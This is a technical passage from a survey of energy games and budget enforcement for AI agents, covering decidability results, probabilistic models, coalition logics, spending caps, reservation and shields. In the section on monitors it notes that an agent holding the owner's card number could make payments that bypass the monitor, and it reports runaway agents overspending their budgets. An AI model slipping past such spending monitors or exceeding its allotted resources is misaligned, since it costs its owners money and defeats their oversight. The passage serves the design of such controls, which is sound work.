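An owner can avoid the problem by limiting how deeply agents may call one another. With five kinds of waiting task and at most ten waiting at once, there are 12,207,031 possible stacks. The resulting graph is large but finite, so all the earlier methods apply.

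A stack with only one kind of item is a counter. It might record how many jobs are in a queue of unlimited length, with different moves available when the queue is empty. Abdulla and colleagues prove that the given-credit problem is decidable for games with one such counter and one resource. They show that the winning combinations of queue length and credit have a finite description. A program can try possible descriptions one by one and check whether each proves that the agent wins. At the same time, it can explore the game move by move, which eventually reveals any loss, because an agent that can't win runs out of its resource after finitely many moves.

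With two resources, the given-credit problem becomes undecidable again, because the game can simulate a machine with counters x and y. It keeps the first resource at x, the second at y and the queue at x + y jobs. If the agent claims that y is zero, the environment can dispute it by emptying the queue, which takes one unit of the first resource per job. With x = 3 and y = 0, the queue holds three jobs and the agent has exactly enough. With x = 3 and y = 2, the queue holds five jobs and the agent falls two units short. A claim that x is zero works the same way with the second resource. The agent also can't subtract from a counter at zero, because that would overdraw the matching resource.

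In both undecidable cases, the agent's budget is shared across all calls or jobs and must never fall below zero. Sağlam and Zetzsche (2026), in *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters*, found a different arrangement that remains decidable. Each item on the stack has its own set of accounts, which may go negative while that item is on top. The agent loses if play removes an item of the wrong kind or one whose accounts aren't all exactly zero. For sub-agents, this means each one must bring its accounts to zero before it returns control to its caller.

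Sağlam and Zetzsche show that a program can decide these games in exponential time, whether or not the stack's starting contents are fixed. With two accounts per item, this result holds only if both can go negative. If one has to stay at or above zero, the games become undecidable.

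## The environment as an opponent, as chance, or as something with limits

In an energy game, everything outside the agent acts as one opponent. That seems to count against using these games to model deployed agents, which deal with indifferent services, ordinary users and occasionally an attacker. A provider that raises its prices isn't trying to bankrupt an agent, and neither, usually, is a customer who asks a long question. The agent's owner can't predict which of these parties will cause the next expense.

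The environment can be the opponent in this definition without having motives. The agent wins if its strategy works against every strategy τ of the environment, and τ is only a rule for picking among the moves on the graph. "On every play" therefore means in every possible sequence of listed responses. To use such a guarantee, the owner needs to know which responses can occur at each position and the most that each can consume, but not how likely they are or what causes them. The guarantee doesn't cover any play that includes a response missing from the list.

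If the environment picks its responses at random, some strategy τ would have produced the same sequence, so the agent's strategy survives it. The same reasoning applies to a service that changes owners halfway through a task, a user who learns from the agent's replies, and ten unrelated services that respond in no particular order. If a response uses less of a resource than its listed maximum, the agent has more left than it planned for, which is harmless unless that resource has a strict ceiling.

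### What a rare response costs

This generality gets expensive when a response is bad but rare. In the sell-and-buy game, a surge price of (−2, +1) defeats every starting credit. Suppose this surge affects one purchase in a million, at random. Only purchases change the total of money and calls, by +1 at the normal price and −1 in a surge. If the agent buys only when it has no calls left, it overdraws only when the total reaches zero. From a total of T, the chance that this ever happens is

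(q / (1 − q))^T,

where q is the probability of a surge and is less than one half. With q at one in a million and a total of only 2, the agent has about one chance in a trillion of ever running out. It still loses the energy game from every credit, because a rare surge and a frequent one are the same move on the graph.

A rare response can also leave a game winnable but increase the budget the agent needs to win. With a surge price of (−1000, +1001), the agent needs a total of 1,000, compared with 1 if there are no surges. The owner may do better to remove the response from the graph. If every order has a price limit, a surge leads to a refused order with weight (0, 0), and the agent keeps its budgets while it waits for a better price.

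### An opponent with a budget

An attacker who floods a support agent with junk requests has expenses too. *Energy Games with Resource-Bounded Environments* (Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, 2022) models these expenses. In a *both-bounded* energy game, every move carries two weights, one for each player, and the agent also wins if the environment runs out of energy first. If both run out on the same move, the player who made that move loses.

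Suppose each junk request uses one unit of the attacker's budget and three of the agent's, and the attacker may send any number of requests. In an ordinary energy game, no amount of credit is enough for the agent. If the attacker has only 10 units, the agent needs exactly 30. If the agent's owner doesn't know the attacker's budget, they can safely overestimate it and underestimate how much of it each request uses.

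This game is easy to solve because the attacker's budget only falls. A solver can make 11 copies of each position, one for each amount the attacker might have left, and treat the result as an ordinary energy game. The three-step task did something similar by allowing the environment only one rejection. Kupferman and Shamash Halevy show that this way of recording the environment's levels works whenever they have an upper limit.

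If both sides can build up their resources without limit, an algorithm can decide the winner only when each side has a single resource. With two on either side, the problem is undecidable, and the proof is much like the earlier one for two resources and a job queue.

Even when each player has only one resource, the agent may need unlimited memory. In an example from the paper, the environment can repeat a loop that gives both players one unit each time. When it moves on, the agent must repeat a second loop, which takes one unit from each player, until both are at exactly zero. The agent's next move then takes the environment's level below zero. A controller that can't read its own level has to count the environment's rounds, and the environment can always repeat its loop more times than a controller with finite memory can count. An agent that can read its own level can tell when both have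 reached zero, since the two levels are equal throughout both loops.

### When chance replaces the opponent

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the same kind of graph, except that moves from positions the agent doesn't own have fixed probabilities. In *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives*, Mayr, Schewe and colleagues (2017) distinguish three kinds of guarantee. The agent achieves a goal *surely* if it does so on every play, and *almost surely* if it does so with probability one. It achieves the goal *limit-surely* if, for every probability above zero, it has a strategy that fails with at most that probability.

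For the budgets alone, avoiding an overdraft with probability one is as hard as avoiding it on every play, because an overdraft happens after finitely many moves and any finite sequence of possible responses has a positive probability. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that a solver can treat chance as an opponent. For example, if each purchase has a one-in-three chance of being a bad surge, an agent with a total of 10 meets ten surges in a row with probability 1 in 59,049, and no larger total brings the risk to zero. The argument works for any number of resources, so the earlier complexity results carry over.

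The two promises differ once the agent also has to achieve something. In Chatterjee and Doyen's example, the agent must succeed at a task again and again. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half. A success uses 20 units of energy and a failure uses 10, and the agent can recharge between attempts for as long as it likes. On one possible play, the agent never runs out of energy but every attempt fails. An endless run of failures has probability zero, so the agent meets this goal with probability one, though not on every play.

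A solver has to treat random outcomes as an opponent's choices when it checks the budget and as fair chance when it checks the duty. Chatterjee and Doyen combine the two checks in one game. At each random position, an opponent can either pick the outcome itself, which tests the budget, or let the agent pick, which tests whether success is still possible. The agent is credited with a success each time the opponent picks, so the opponent can't make the agent fail its duty by always picking.

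Other duties can make the agent depend on an unlimited balance. An example from Mayr and colleagues fits an agent that can ask a human for money. Each job gains one unit with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses one. After a bad job, the agent can either take the loss or ask for help and gain a unit instead. The human will help any finite number of times, but not forever.

Here again, the agent can succeed almost surely by reading its balance and asking only when it has too few units. After each request it has one unit, and the chance that it ever needs to ask again is 1/4. The chance of at least n more requests is (1/4)^n, so the probability that it keeps asking forever is zero. But if it stopped asking permanently, a long enough run of bad jobs could still take its balance below zero. Mayr and colleagues prove that no controller with finite memory can succeed here, correcting a claim by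 Chatterjee and Doyen.

Finite memory is enough if the owner instead wants positive long-run averages for the other resources. Dantam and Mayr (2024), in *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, use a controller that normally works towards those averages and, when the protected budget runs low, switches to a "bailout" that only rebuilds that budget. The controller counts the balance only up to a fixed bound, so some of its bailouts are unnecessary. With a high enough bound, these are too rare to stop the averages from being positive.

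*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) offers a simpler model for quotas. Actions can only use up the resource, and certain positions refill it to capacity. In an example with a capacity of 20, the agent heads for its target only if it has at least 10 units, and otherwise goes to refill. A short list of such thresholds is enough to describe a strategy, even if the capacity is a billion. Blahoudek and colleagues preferred this model partly because energy MDPs are at least as hard to solve as mean-payoff games, which had no known polynomial-time algorithm at the time.

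The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent can protect one resource and meet a further goal with probability one.

| Further goal | Complexity | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| None | in P | the equivalence with energy games |
| Succeed again and again | in NP and coNP, pseudo-polynomial | Chatterjee and Doyen |
| Any parity condition | in NP and coNP, pseudo-polynomial | Mayr and colleagues |
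| Positive averages for other resources | pseudo-polynomial | Dantam and Mayr |
| Succeed again and again, with refills to capacity | in P | Blahoudek and colleagues |

*Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* (Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2015) studies a model with several resources in which neither the agent nor chance can make a move that would overdraw a resource. With two resources, it is undecidable whether the agent can reach a target, for all three kinds of promise. The problem becomes decidable if only the agent's moves change the resource levels. An owner can put an energy game into that form by letting chance pick how much is used and having the agent's next move subtract that amount. An algorithm can therefore decide whether an agent can finish a task within several budgets with probability one.

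### Where the odds come from

An owner who can't be certain that an agent will never overdraw may accept a probability of at least p that it won't. If a third of purchases are bad surges, the earlier formula gives this probability as 1 − (1/2)^T for an agent with a total of T. A total of 10 keeps the risk below one in a thousand, and a total of 20 keeps it below one in a million. Mayr and colleagues have the same formula in an example where the level tends to rise.

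These figures depend heavily on the odds. If the true share of surges is 45% instead of a third, the risk with a total of 10 is about 13%. If it is half or more, the agent is certain to run out eventually, whatever its credit. The formula also assumes that purchases are independent. If surges come in runs of twenty, say during an outage at a supplier, an agent that starts a run with a total of 10 will run out before it ends. An attacker could do even more damage by waiting until the balance is low.

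Estimating how often rare events happen takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that surges affect at most one purchase in a million, an owner needs to observe about three million purchases without a surge. Those purchases must also resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure when users, suppliers and attackers keep changing. A limit on the price of a purchase is easier to establish, because the owner can write it into a contract or an order.

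Computing the best achievable probability can also take a long time. Dantam and Mayr report an algorithm that approximates it in doubly exponential time for games with one resource and a parity condition, even when the game contains an opponent as well as chance.

### A hard floor with a good average

An owner who roughly knows the odds can use them without risking the budget if they turn out to be wrong. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) call this *beyond worst-case synthesis*. It means finding one strategy that meets a minimum requirement against every possible environment and also achieves a good expected result against a probabilistic model of the likely one.

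In their example, a commuter must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can make it take more than an hour. Cycling reliably takes 45 minutes. The commuter does better by trying the train and going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row, which takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58.

The agent that answers customers' questions can do something similar. It needs a credit of 3 to win, which it does by always calling the large model. Suppose nine in ten customers pay for an answer from the small model, but only one in ten pays the full price for an answer from the large one. The agent then earns an average of 0.8 units per question with the small model and 0.2 with the large one. It can call the small model whenever it has at least 4 units, because it will still have 3 if the customer refuses to pay. When it has exactly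 3, it calls the large model.

This strategy never overdraws, and its long-run average is 0.8, as high as if the agent always called the small model. If the odds are wrong, the agent loses only the good average. Even if every customer refuses to pay or demands a discount, its balance falls to 3 and stays there. Bruyère and colleagues separate the worst-case requirement from the average in the same way, but in a general setting. Their probabilistic model may leave out some responses altogether, and the worst-case requirement still covers them.

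For long-run averages of one resource, they place the problem in NP and coNP, and note that it would be in P if mean-payoff games were. The November 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games therefore puts it in P. If the agent has to reach a target within a fixed cost and also keep the expected cost low, as the commuter does, the problem is NP-hard but has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

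A minimum average doesn't prevent an overdraft, so Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný (2016), in *Optimizing the Expected Mean Payoff in Energy Markov Decision Processes*, require the level to stay at or above zero on every play. Among the strategies that achieve this, they look for the one with the best expected average. Such a strategy may not exist, because the agent can sometimes get ever closer to the best value without reaching it. They show that it does exist if every position is reachable from every other and the agent can always, with probability one, raise its level beyond any bound without risking an overdraft. The question-answering agent meets both conditions. In other cases, an algorithm can get within any chosen error ε > 0 of the best value, in time polynomial in the size of the graph, the numerical values of the weights and 1/ε. Their results cover one resource.

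*Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (Clemente and Raskin, 2015) handles several resources, but only their averages. In its example, a machine can serve tasks in a slow mode that uses little energy or a fast mode that uses a lot. Always using the slow mode takes 3 units of energy per task on average, but up to 60 units of time. Repeatedly serving one task in slow mode and then three in fast mode guarantees an average of at most 24 units of time, including switching time, but raises the expected energy use to 14.

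They prove that this combined problem is coNP-complete, but that it can be solved in polynomial time if the worst-case average has to hold only with probability one. The weaker guarantee therefore seems to make the computation easier for averages, but it doesn't for the floor on a budget.

### Assumptions that can fail

An owner can also assume a limit on how badly the environment behaves, which falls between assuming full hostility and assuming known odds. Suppose there will be at most r bad surges, each with weight (−2, +1), and all other purchases are at the normal price. The agent then needs r + 1 units of money and calls combined. Even if the first r purchases are all surges, the agent has one unit left, which is enough to continue at normal prices. The same total works under the weaker assumption that surges never outnumber normal purchases by more than r, which allows surges to continue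 forever.

The guarantee is that the agent never overdraws if the assumption holds, so it no longer applies once there are more surges than the assumption allows. Whether the agent then overdraws depends on its balance. An agent that has built up a total of 50 can survive another 49 surges in a row, while one that is down to its last unit overdraws at the next surge.

The owner can also plan for the assumption to fail by adding one unit of credit. Suppose the agent can save its work and stop at any time by using one call. It starts with r + 2 units, buys only when it has no calls left, and stops if its total falls to 1. If there are at most r surges, it runs forever. If there are more, it may have to stop, but it never overdraws. The total can only reach 1 through a surge that takes the agent from (2, 0) to (0, 1), which leaves the one call it needs to stop.

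### Several agents with their own aims

An agent's environment may include other agents, some of which cooperate with it. *Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Technical Report*, study RB±ATL, a version with budgets in which actions can use up or produce resources. Its formulas can state that a coalition with a given budget has a strategy to make something true at the next step, to keep it true forever, or to keep one thing true until another becomes true.

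As in an energy game, the coalition has to stay within b at every step. Each such formula describes a game in which the coalition is the agent, b is its initial credit, and everyone outside the coalition is the environment, whatever their own aims.

Alechina and colleagues give an example with two agents and two resources. The first agent can turn one unit of the second resource into two units of the first, and needs five units of the first to finish the task. Alone, it must start with three units of the first resource and one of the second, or (3, 1). The second agent can turn one unit of the first resource back into one of the second. Together they need only (0, 1), because they can alternate exchanges, four by the first agent and three by the second, to reach (5, 0). The smaller budget is enough only if the second agent cooperates, so that agent must belong to the coalition.

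Separate aims need separate formulas, and owners must take care when they combine them. Suppose two formulas state that each of two agents can finish its own task with 8 API calls, whatever the other does. Both can be true without implying that a shared quota of 10 calls is enough for both tasks. To check this, the owner has to ask whether the two agents as a coalition can complete both tasks with 10 calls. One formula can also contain another. For example, an owner could ask whether a support agent with 20 calls can reach a point from which a billing agent could issue a refund with 2 calls of its own.

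RB±ATL lets every agent idle without using any resources. A coalition that has completed its task within budget can therefore idle forever, and a checker needs to examine only the finite part of the run before that. Alechina and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in a given system, but that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with exponential memory. They note that a closely related logic without this idle action is undecidable.

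Schmitz reports that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for RB±ATL*, an extension that allows more complicated conditions over time. The proof translates the problem into energy parity games with several resources, so one can also use solvers for those games to answer questions about coalitions.

Simpler versions are easier to check. If actions can only use up resources, *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) gives a running time proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula to the power 2r + 1, where r is the number of resources. In *Parity-energy ATL for Qualitative and Quantitative Reasoning in MAS*, Della Monica and Murano (2018) also let teams produce energy, but track only one energy level. The team must keep that level within a given range while meeting a parity condition. They place the problem in P, NP or EXPTIME, depending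 on whether the range has limits at both ends, one end or neither.

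## Spending caps and filters that act while the agent runs

An owner can stop an agent from overspending without solving a game. A *run-time cap* is a check outside the agent that blocks any action the remaining budget can't cover. It works without a graph, a list of the environment's possible responses or an assumption about who the opponent is. But a cap isn't always enough, so computing a winning set is still sometimes necessary.

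### What a monitor can enforce

Never overdrawing a budget is a *safety property*, which means that every violation happens within finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has access only to the steps so far. It can't enforce "the agent may overdraw if it repays later", because the agent might stop before repaying. Nor can it enforce "the agent eventually answers every customer", because halting the agent would leave the remaining customers unanswered.

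A simple counter is enough to enforce a budget if stopping uses no resources and the owner knows in advance the most that each action can use. Suppose the agent's level is ℓ and its next action can use at most u, both vectors with one entry per resource. The cap allows the action only if ℓ is at least u in every entry. The level afterwards is then at least ℓ − u, which has no negative entries, and the same check applies to the next action. If no action passes, the agent stops.

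Schneider also points out that several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their separate rules, so an owner can give each resource its own counter. In the earlier examples, money and calls could each last alone but not together. Separate counters work here because the agent can always stop for free. It can therefore win from any of its positions at any non-negative level, as it could in the three-step task when giving up was free, and a solver would have nothing to compute.

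A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can't prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Halting the program can enforce a rule only if the actions the monitor can't prevent never break the rule by themselves. For example, a monitor can block logins for a while after a failure, but it can't make sure that a delivery follows each request in time.

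A monitor can observe the price surges in the earlier games but can't prevent them, so a cap must refuse a purchase beforehand unless the agent could pay the surge price. Running charges are harder. Suppose an agent rents a machine for 2 units of money an hour, and the provider takes up to three hours to process a cancellation. If a monitor halts the agent when its money runs out, the rental charges continue. Somebody has to cancel while the agent still has at least 6 units, enough to pay for those three hours.

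The monitor must also record every payment, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor's records. An agent that holds the owner's credit card number can make payments that bypass the monitor.

### Reserving the most that a call can cost

Enforcing a cap requires knowing in advance the most each call could use, but model providers report a call's token count only after it returns. Ye and Tan (2026) conclude in *Agent Contracts* that a monitor can't prevent one large call from exceeding the budget and can only stop the calls after it. Their system gives each agent a contract that limits several resources, such as tokens, API calls, web searches and money. In a test with 50 research topics, it halted a runaway agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000.

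That is 40% too much, but a late check still prevents the worst losses. Ye and Tan cite a team whose agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop that lasted eleven days in late 2025 and cost $47,000. A check after each call would have stopped the loop at the limit plus the cost of one call, or of several if they ran at the same time.

*Reservation* removes the overshoot by setting aside the most a call could cost before sending it. The caller can usually work out this maximum by estimating the input's length and limiting the output's. The procedure has four steps.

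1. Estimate the most that the action can use of each resource.
2. In one indivisible step, check that every balance covers its estimate and subtract the estimates. If any balance is too low, refuse the action and subtract nothing.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Read the actual use and return the difference to the balances. If the outcome is unclear, return nothing.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens, 20 cents and four API calls, and each request to a model can use at most 4,000 tokens, 7 cents and one API call. The table shows what is available after each event.

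| Event | Tokens | Cents | API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Reserve for request A | 6,000 | 13 | 3 |
| Reserve for request B | 2,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuse request C | 2,000 | 6 | 2 |
| A returns, having used 1,500 tokens, 3 cents and one call | 4,500 | 10 | 2 |
| Reserve for request C | 500 | 3 | 1 |
| B times out | 500 | 3 | 1 |
| C returns, having used 2,000 tokens, 4 cents and one call | 2,500 | 6 | 1 |

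The agent has enough API calls for request C from the beginning, but it must wait for A to return before it has enough tokens and money. Nobody knows what B used, so the cap counts B's full reservation as used. The real balances may be higher than the recorded ones, but they can't be lower if the estimates are right.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds this procedure into a system for running long-lived agents. The system can reserve resources such as model calls, tokens, transferred data and processor time. It releases a reservation if it can confirm that the action never started, and charges the maximum if the action may have happened and no better measurement exists. After a crash, it doesn't blindly repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, which could make the owner pay twice. Each charge also counts against the budgets of all the agent's ancestors, so an agent can't enlarge its budget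 by creating helpers.

Zhang warns that these counters don't measure physical requests, provider bills or money, because one counted model call can include several attempts. An owner who wants a limit in dollars needs an estimate that includes retries.

Ye and Tan use a similar rule for delegation, under which the budgets an agent hands out can't add up to more than its own. They report no violations in the 50 research tasks. In another experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, they used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, compared with 34,606 when they had up to six rounds and no token limit. They solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the average was so far below 50,000, the limit on rounds and the budget reminders in the agents' prompts probably saved more tokens than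 the token cap did.

### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that overran their budgets. Khan searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks, which belong to 18 larger software families, for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each framework had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway costs. Of the 167 candidate reports, 110 stated a loss, described a specific cause or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

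A second person labelled the reports without seeing the original labels. The two sets matched in 89% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. This agreement doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63, because the raters chose between "fixed bug", "unfixed bug", "maintainer's comment" and "feature request", while the 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan calls editorial. The raters agreed much less about what had caused each problem, with a kappa of 0.44.

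The collection shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having had them. In a separate check of 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords, 12 had similar reports, although only one person rated those reports. The losses include $235 in four days for one user and about $2,150 for another. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

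Khan also tested several caps on a retry loop from one of these reports, with a limit of two cents. The loop overspent in all 30 runs under three frameworks that limit the number of steps, and also under two tools that track money but check it only after each call. It never overspent in 30 runs under Khan's own library, which reserves the estimated cost before each call. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well, so the library showed no advantage in keeping a single agent within budget.

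The thirty runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the models' output, so they are weaker evidence than thirty varied runs would be. Another 160 runs of the library, with different amounts of randomness, are more informative, and none of them overspent. Khan also compared the library with the software from *Agent Contracts* and found that both can refuse calls in advance, which makes them equally good at keeping to the budget.

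### Several agents with one budget

A spending cap can fail when several agents spend from the same budget at once. In Khan's test, three sub-agents share 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each makes one call that costs 23 units. In the careless version, each sub-agent checks the balance, sends its call and records the cost when the answer arrives. All three see 60 units before any cost is recorded, so they spend a total of 69. This happens in all 30 trials.

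The careful version uses a *lock*, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and change the balance. Each must reserve 31 units before its call. Two reservations would need 62 units, more than the 60 available, so only one sub-agent can make its call, and none of the 30 trials overspent. The lock helps only when combined with the reservation. If the sub-agents took turns checking the balance but recorded their costs after their calls, each would still see 60 units.

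This version used only 23 of its 60 units because the two sub-agents that were refused gave up. The first call left 37 units, so one of the two sub-agents could have made its call by waiting and retrying.

Khan's library instead prevents the careless version by using Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it after handing it on. The parent agent therefore has to split its budget among the sub-agents. With 60 units, each gets 20 and can't reserve the 31 needed for a call, so none of them makes one. With 100 units, each gets 33 and all three succeed. Unlike the lock, this protection can't be forgotten by a programmer, but splitting ties up more of the budget. Three sub-agents need 93 units if they have separate budgets, but only 77 if they take turns with a shared one.

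### What the estimates depend on

Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost. Most of the excess returns to the budget when a call finishes, but the large reservations limit how many calls can run at once and leave part of the budget unused at the end. In one live test with a cap of five cents, an agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more calls at the average cost, but reservations in that test averaged 5.64 times the cost, or about 1.04 cents per call, which was more than the agent had left.

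The caller can get a tighter estimate by first asking the provider to count the input tokens. Reservations then come close to the actual cost, but each call takes one to two seconds longer.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimate covers all the input the provider bills for, that prices stay the same during the session, and that the provider respects the output limit. For Anthropic's models, Khan's basic estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88, so the library doubles it. Khan reports that reasoning models break the last assumption, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit doesn't cover. It can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. An owner who uses such models should therefore set the provider's separate limit on reasoning and treat the reservation as a backup.

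Finally, the provider must report usage truthfully, since the cap uses these reports to decide how much of a reservation to return. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the actual cost. The agent overspent in 666 of them, by 14% on average. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions, with an average overspend of 23%. An owner can avoid relying on these reports by never returning any part of a reservation. But reservations are four to six times the actual cost per call, so the budget would pay for only a quarter to a sixth as many calls.

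A solved game needs the same assumptions, because its weights come from the same estimates.

### A move that the counter should refuse

A counter checks only the next action, which can cause problems when stopping has a downside. In the game where a surge purchase has weight (−2, +3), the agent wins if its money and calls add up to at least 2. Adding a search move that uses one call, with weight (0, −1), doesn't change the winning set, because the agent never has to search and searching never raises the total.

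Suppose the agent has no money and two calls, or (0, 2), and tries to search. A counter allows this because the agent has enough calls, and the level falls to (0, 1). The agent can then use its last call to sell a report, which takes it to (1, 0). It hasn't overdrawn either budget, but the counter now refuses every action, because selling and searching both need a call and buying calls may cost two units of money. If the agent had sold two reports instead of searching, it could have bought more calls at either price and kept running forever.

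A *filter* is a run-time check that allows a move only if every response to it leaves the agent in the winning set. It blocks the search at (0, 2), where the total would fall to 1, but allows it at (0, 3), where the total would fall only to 2.

| Level | The counter allows | The filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | sell, search | sell |
| (1, 1) | sell, search | sell |
| (2, 0) | buy | buy |
| (0, 3) | sell, search | sell, search |
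| (2, 1) | sell, search, buy | sell, search, buy |

The solver's algorithm removes losing levels round by round. A counter uses the set from before the first removal, and a filter uses the set that remains at the end. Looking a few rounds ahead is better than using a counter but may not be enough. With a surge price of (−1000, +1001), an agent that searches at (0, 1000) can still make 999 sales before it gets stuck, so a check would have to look 1,000 rounds past the search to detect the problem.

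An agent that starts in the winning set always has at least one move that the filter allows. The filter blocks a move only if the environment could then force an overdraft. The agent can choose any allowed move, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions. Once a solver has found the minimal credits, each check takes only a few subtractions and comparisons.

Separate filters for each resource can't replace a joint filter. A money filter would block only purchases that the agent might not be able to pay for, and a calls filter would block only sales and searches when no calls are left. Together they protect both budgets, as Schneider's result on combining monitors implies, but at (1, 0) they block every move.

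Agents that share a budget need a lock around the filter too. If the shared budget is (0, 3) and two sub-agents each check a search at once, the filter allows both because either search alone would leave (0, 2). Together the searches leave (0, 1), which is outside the winning set.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call such a filter a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one by solving a game between the program and its environment. Their example is a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge. A monitor that acted only when the next movement would take the car over the edge would act too late, like the counter that allows the search at (0, 2).

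A shield can give the program a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The owner of a language-model agent could similarly offer the model only the tools it may currently use, or check each tool call the model proposes.

Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse model of the environment, which must include everything the real environment can do but can leave out details that don't affect safety. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same standard for safety, under which an action is safe if the program can stay safe forever afterwards, whatever the environment does.

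*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) presents a shield for an agent that has one refillable resource, such as battery charge, and may be unsure of its position. For each action and each set of positions where the agent might be, the shield stores a minimum resource level. It blocks the action when the agent has less than this, so that the agent can still reach its goal with probability one without running out. The method builds on the refill model of Blahoudek and colleagues, in which the agent always knows its position.

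They tested a planning program with and without the shield. The table shows how often the agent avoided running out of resources and how often it reached its goal within the time allowed.

| Test | Avoided running out, no shield | Avoided running out, shield | Reached goal, no shield | Reached goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 61% | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 6% | 100% | 5% | 87% |
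| Electric car in Manhattan | 99% | 100% | 56% | 50% |

The shield helped the underwater vehicle reach its goal because a vehicle with an empty battery can't move. In Manhattan, the unshielded car took a quicker route with a small risk of running out of energy, and the shield blocked that route. There, the shield raised safety by one percentage point but lowered arrivals by six, though each figure comes from only 100 runs.

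The comparison somewhat favors the shield, because the unshielded planner didn't track its battery and learned only that the trip ended when the battery was empty. Ajdarów and colleagues also didn't test a simple counter, but one would have done little for the vehicle, since it would have stopped the vehicle just before the battery ran out, possibly far from a charger.

A shield of this type keeps the goal within reach but doesn't make the agent go there. On the larger grid, 13% of the shielded vehicles failed to arrive in time even though they never ran out of energy. Computing the shield took about one minute for the Manhattan map, with 22,434 states, and about eight minutes for the grid with only 400. The vehicle's noisy position sensor probably explains the difference, because it creates many more sets of possible positions to consider. In the worst case, the number of sets doubles with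 each additional position.

### When a filter is worth the trouble

A counter needs only an upper limit on how much of each resource an action can use. A filter also needs a graph that includes every possible response, and somebody has to solve the game, which can be very slow with several resources. If the agent can stop at every position without using any resources, the filter allows exactly the same moves as the counter, so the extra work gains nothing.

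The filter becomes useful when stopping does harm. If a safe shutdown always takes one call, the owner can still use a counter that reserves the last call. But the right reserve may depend on what the agent is doing. An agent might need no reserve before it starts moving a customer's data, but 40 calls to finish or undo the move once it is halfway through. There may also be several ways to shut down, as in the earlier example where the agent needs either one unit of money or 1,000 calls. A winning set handles both cases because it lists the minimal levels for each position.

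The filter can only keep enough of the budget in reserve for a shutdown, and the agent still has to carry it out. Basin and colleagues mention later work on monitors that can insert actions as well as block them, and such a monitor could start the shutdown itself.

Filters are also useful when an agent has obligations it hasn't yet met. Schneider considers a seller whose customer has paid in advance. A monitor can block every other action until the seller delivers, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. An owner can get closer to a guarantee by checking the budget before the agent accepts the payment.

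In the earlier task with three steps and at most one rejection, an agent with 9 units of money and 7 calls can't be sure of finishing, but a counter would let it take the job anyway. The agent might make two attempts with the cheap model and one with the expensive model, which would leave it with 4 units of money and no calls. If the environment rejected the last attempt, the agent couldn't try again, and the customer would have paid for an unfinished job. A filter for the reachability version of the game would refuse the job at (9, 7) and accept it at (8, 8). The agent must also make progress once it has started. It can't put off the work forever here because each attempt uses up resources, but it could in a game where some moves use none.

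When resources refill or convert into one another, a filter can be worth using even if stopping harms nobody. An agent stuck at (1, 0) loses all the income it could have earned later. To protect that income, the owner has to leave the free stop out of the graph, because otherwise the solver would count stopping as a win.

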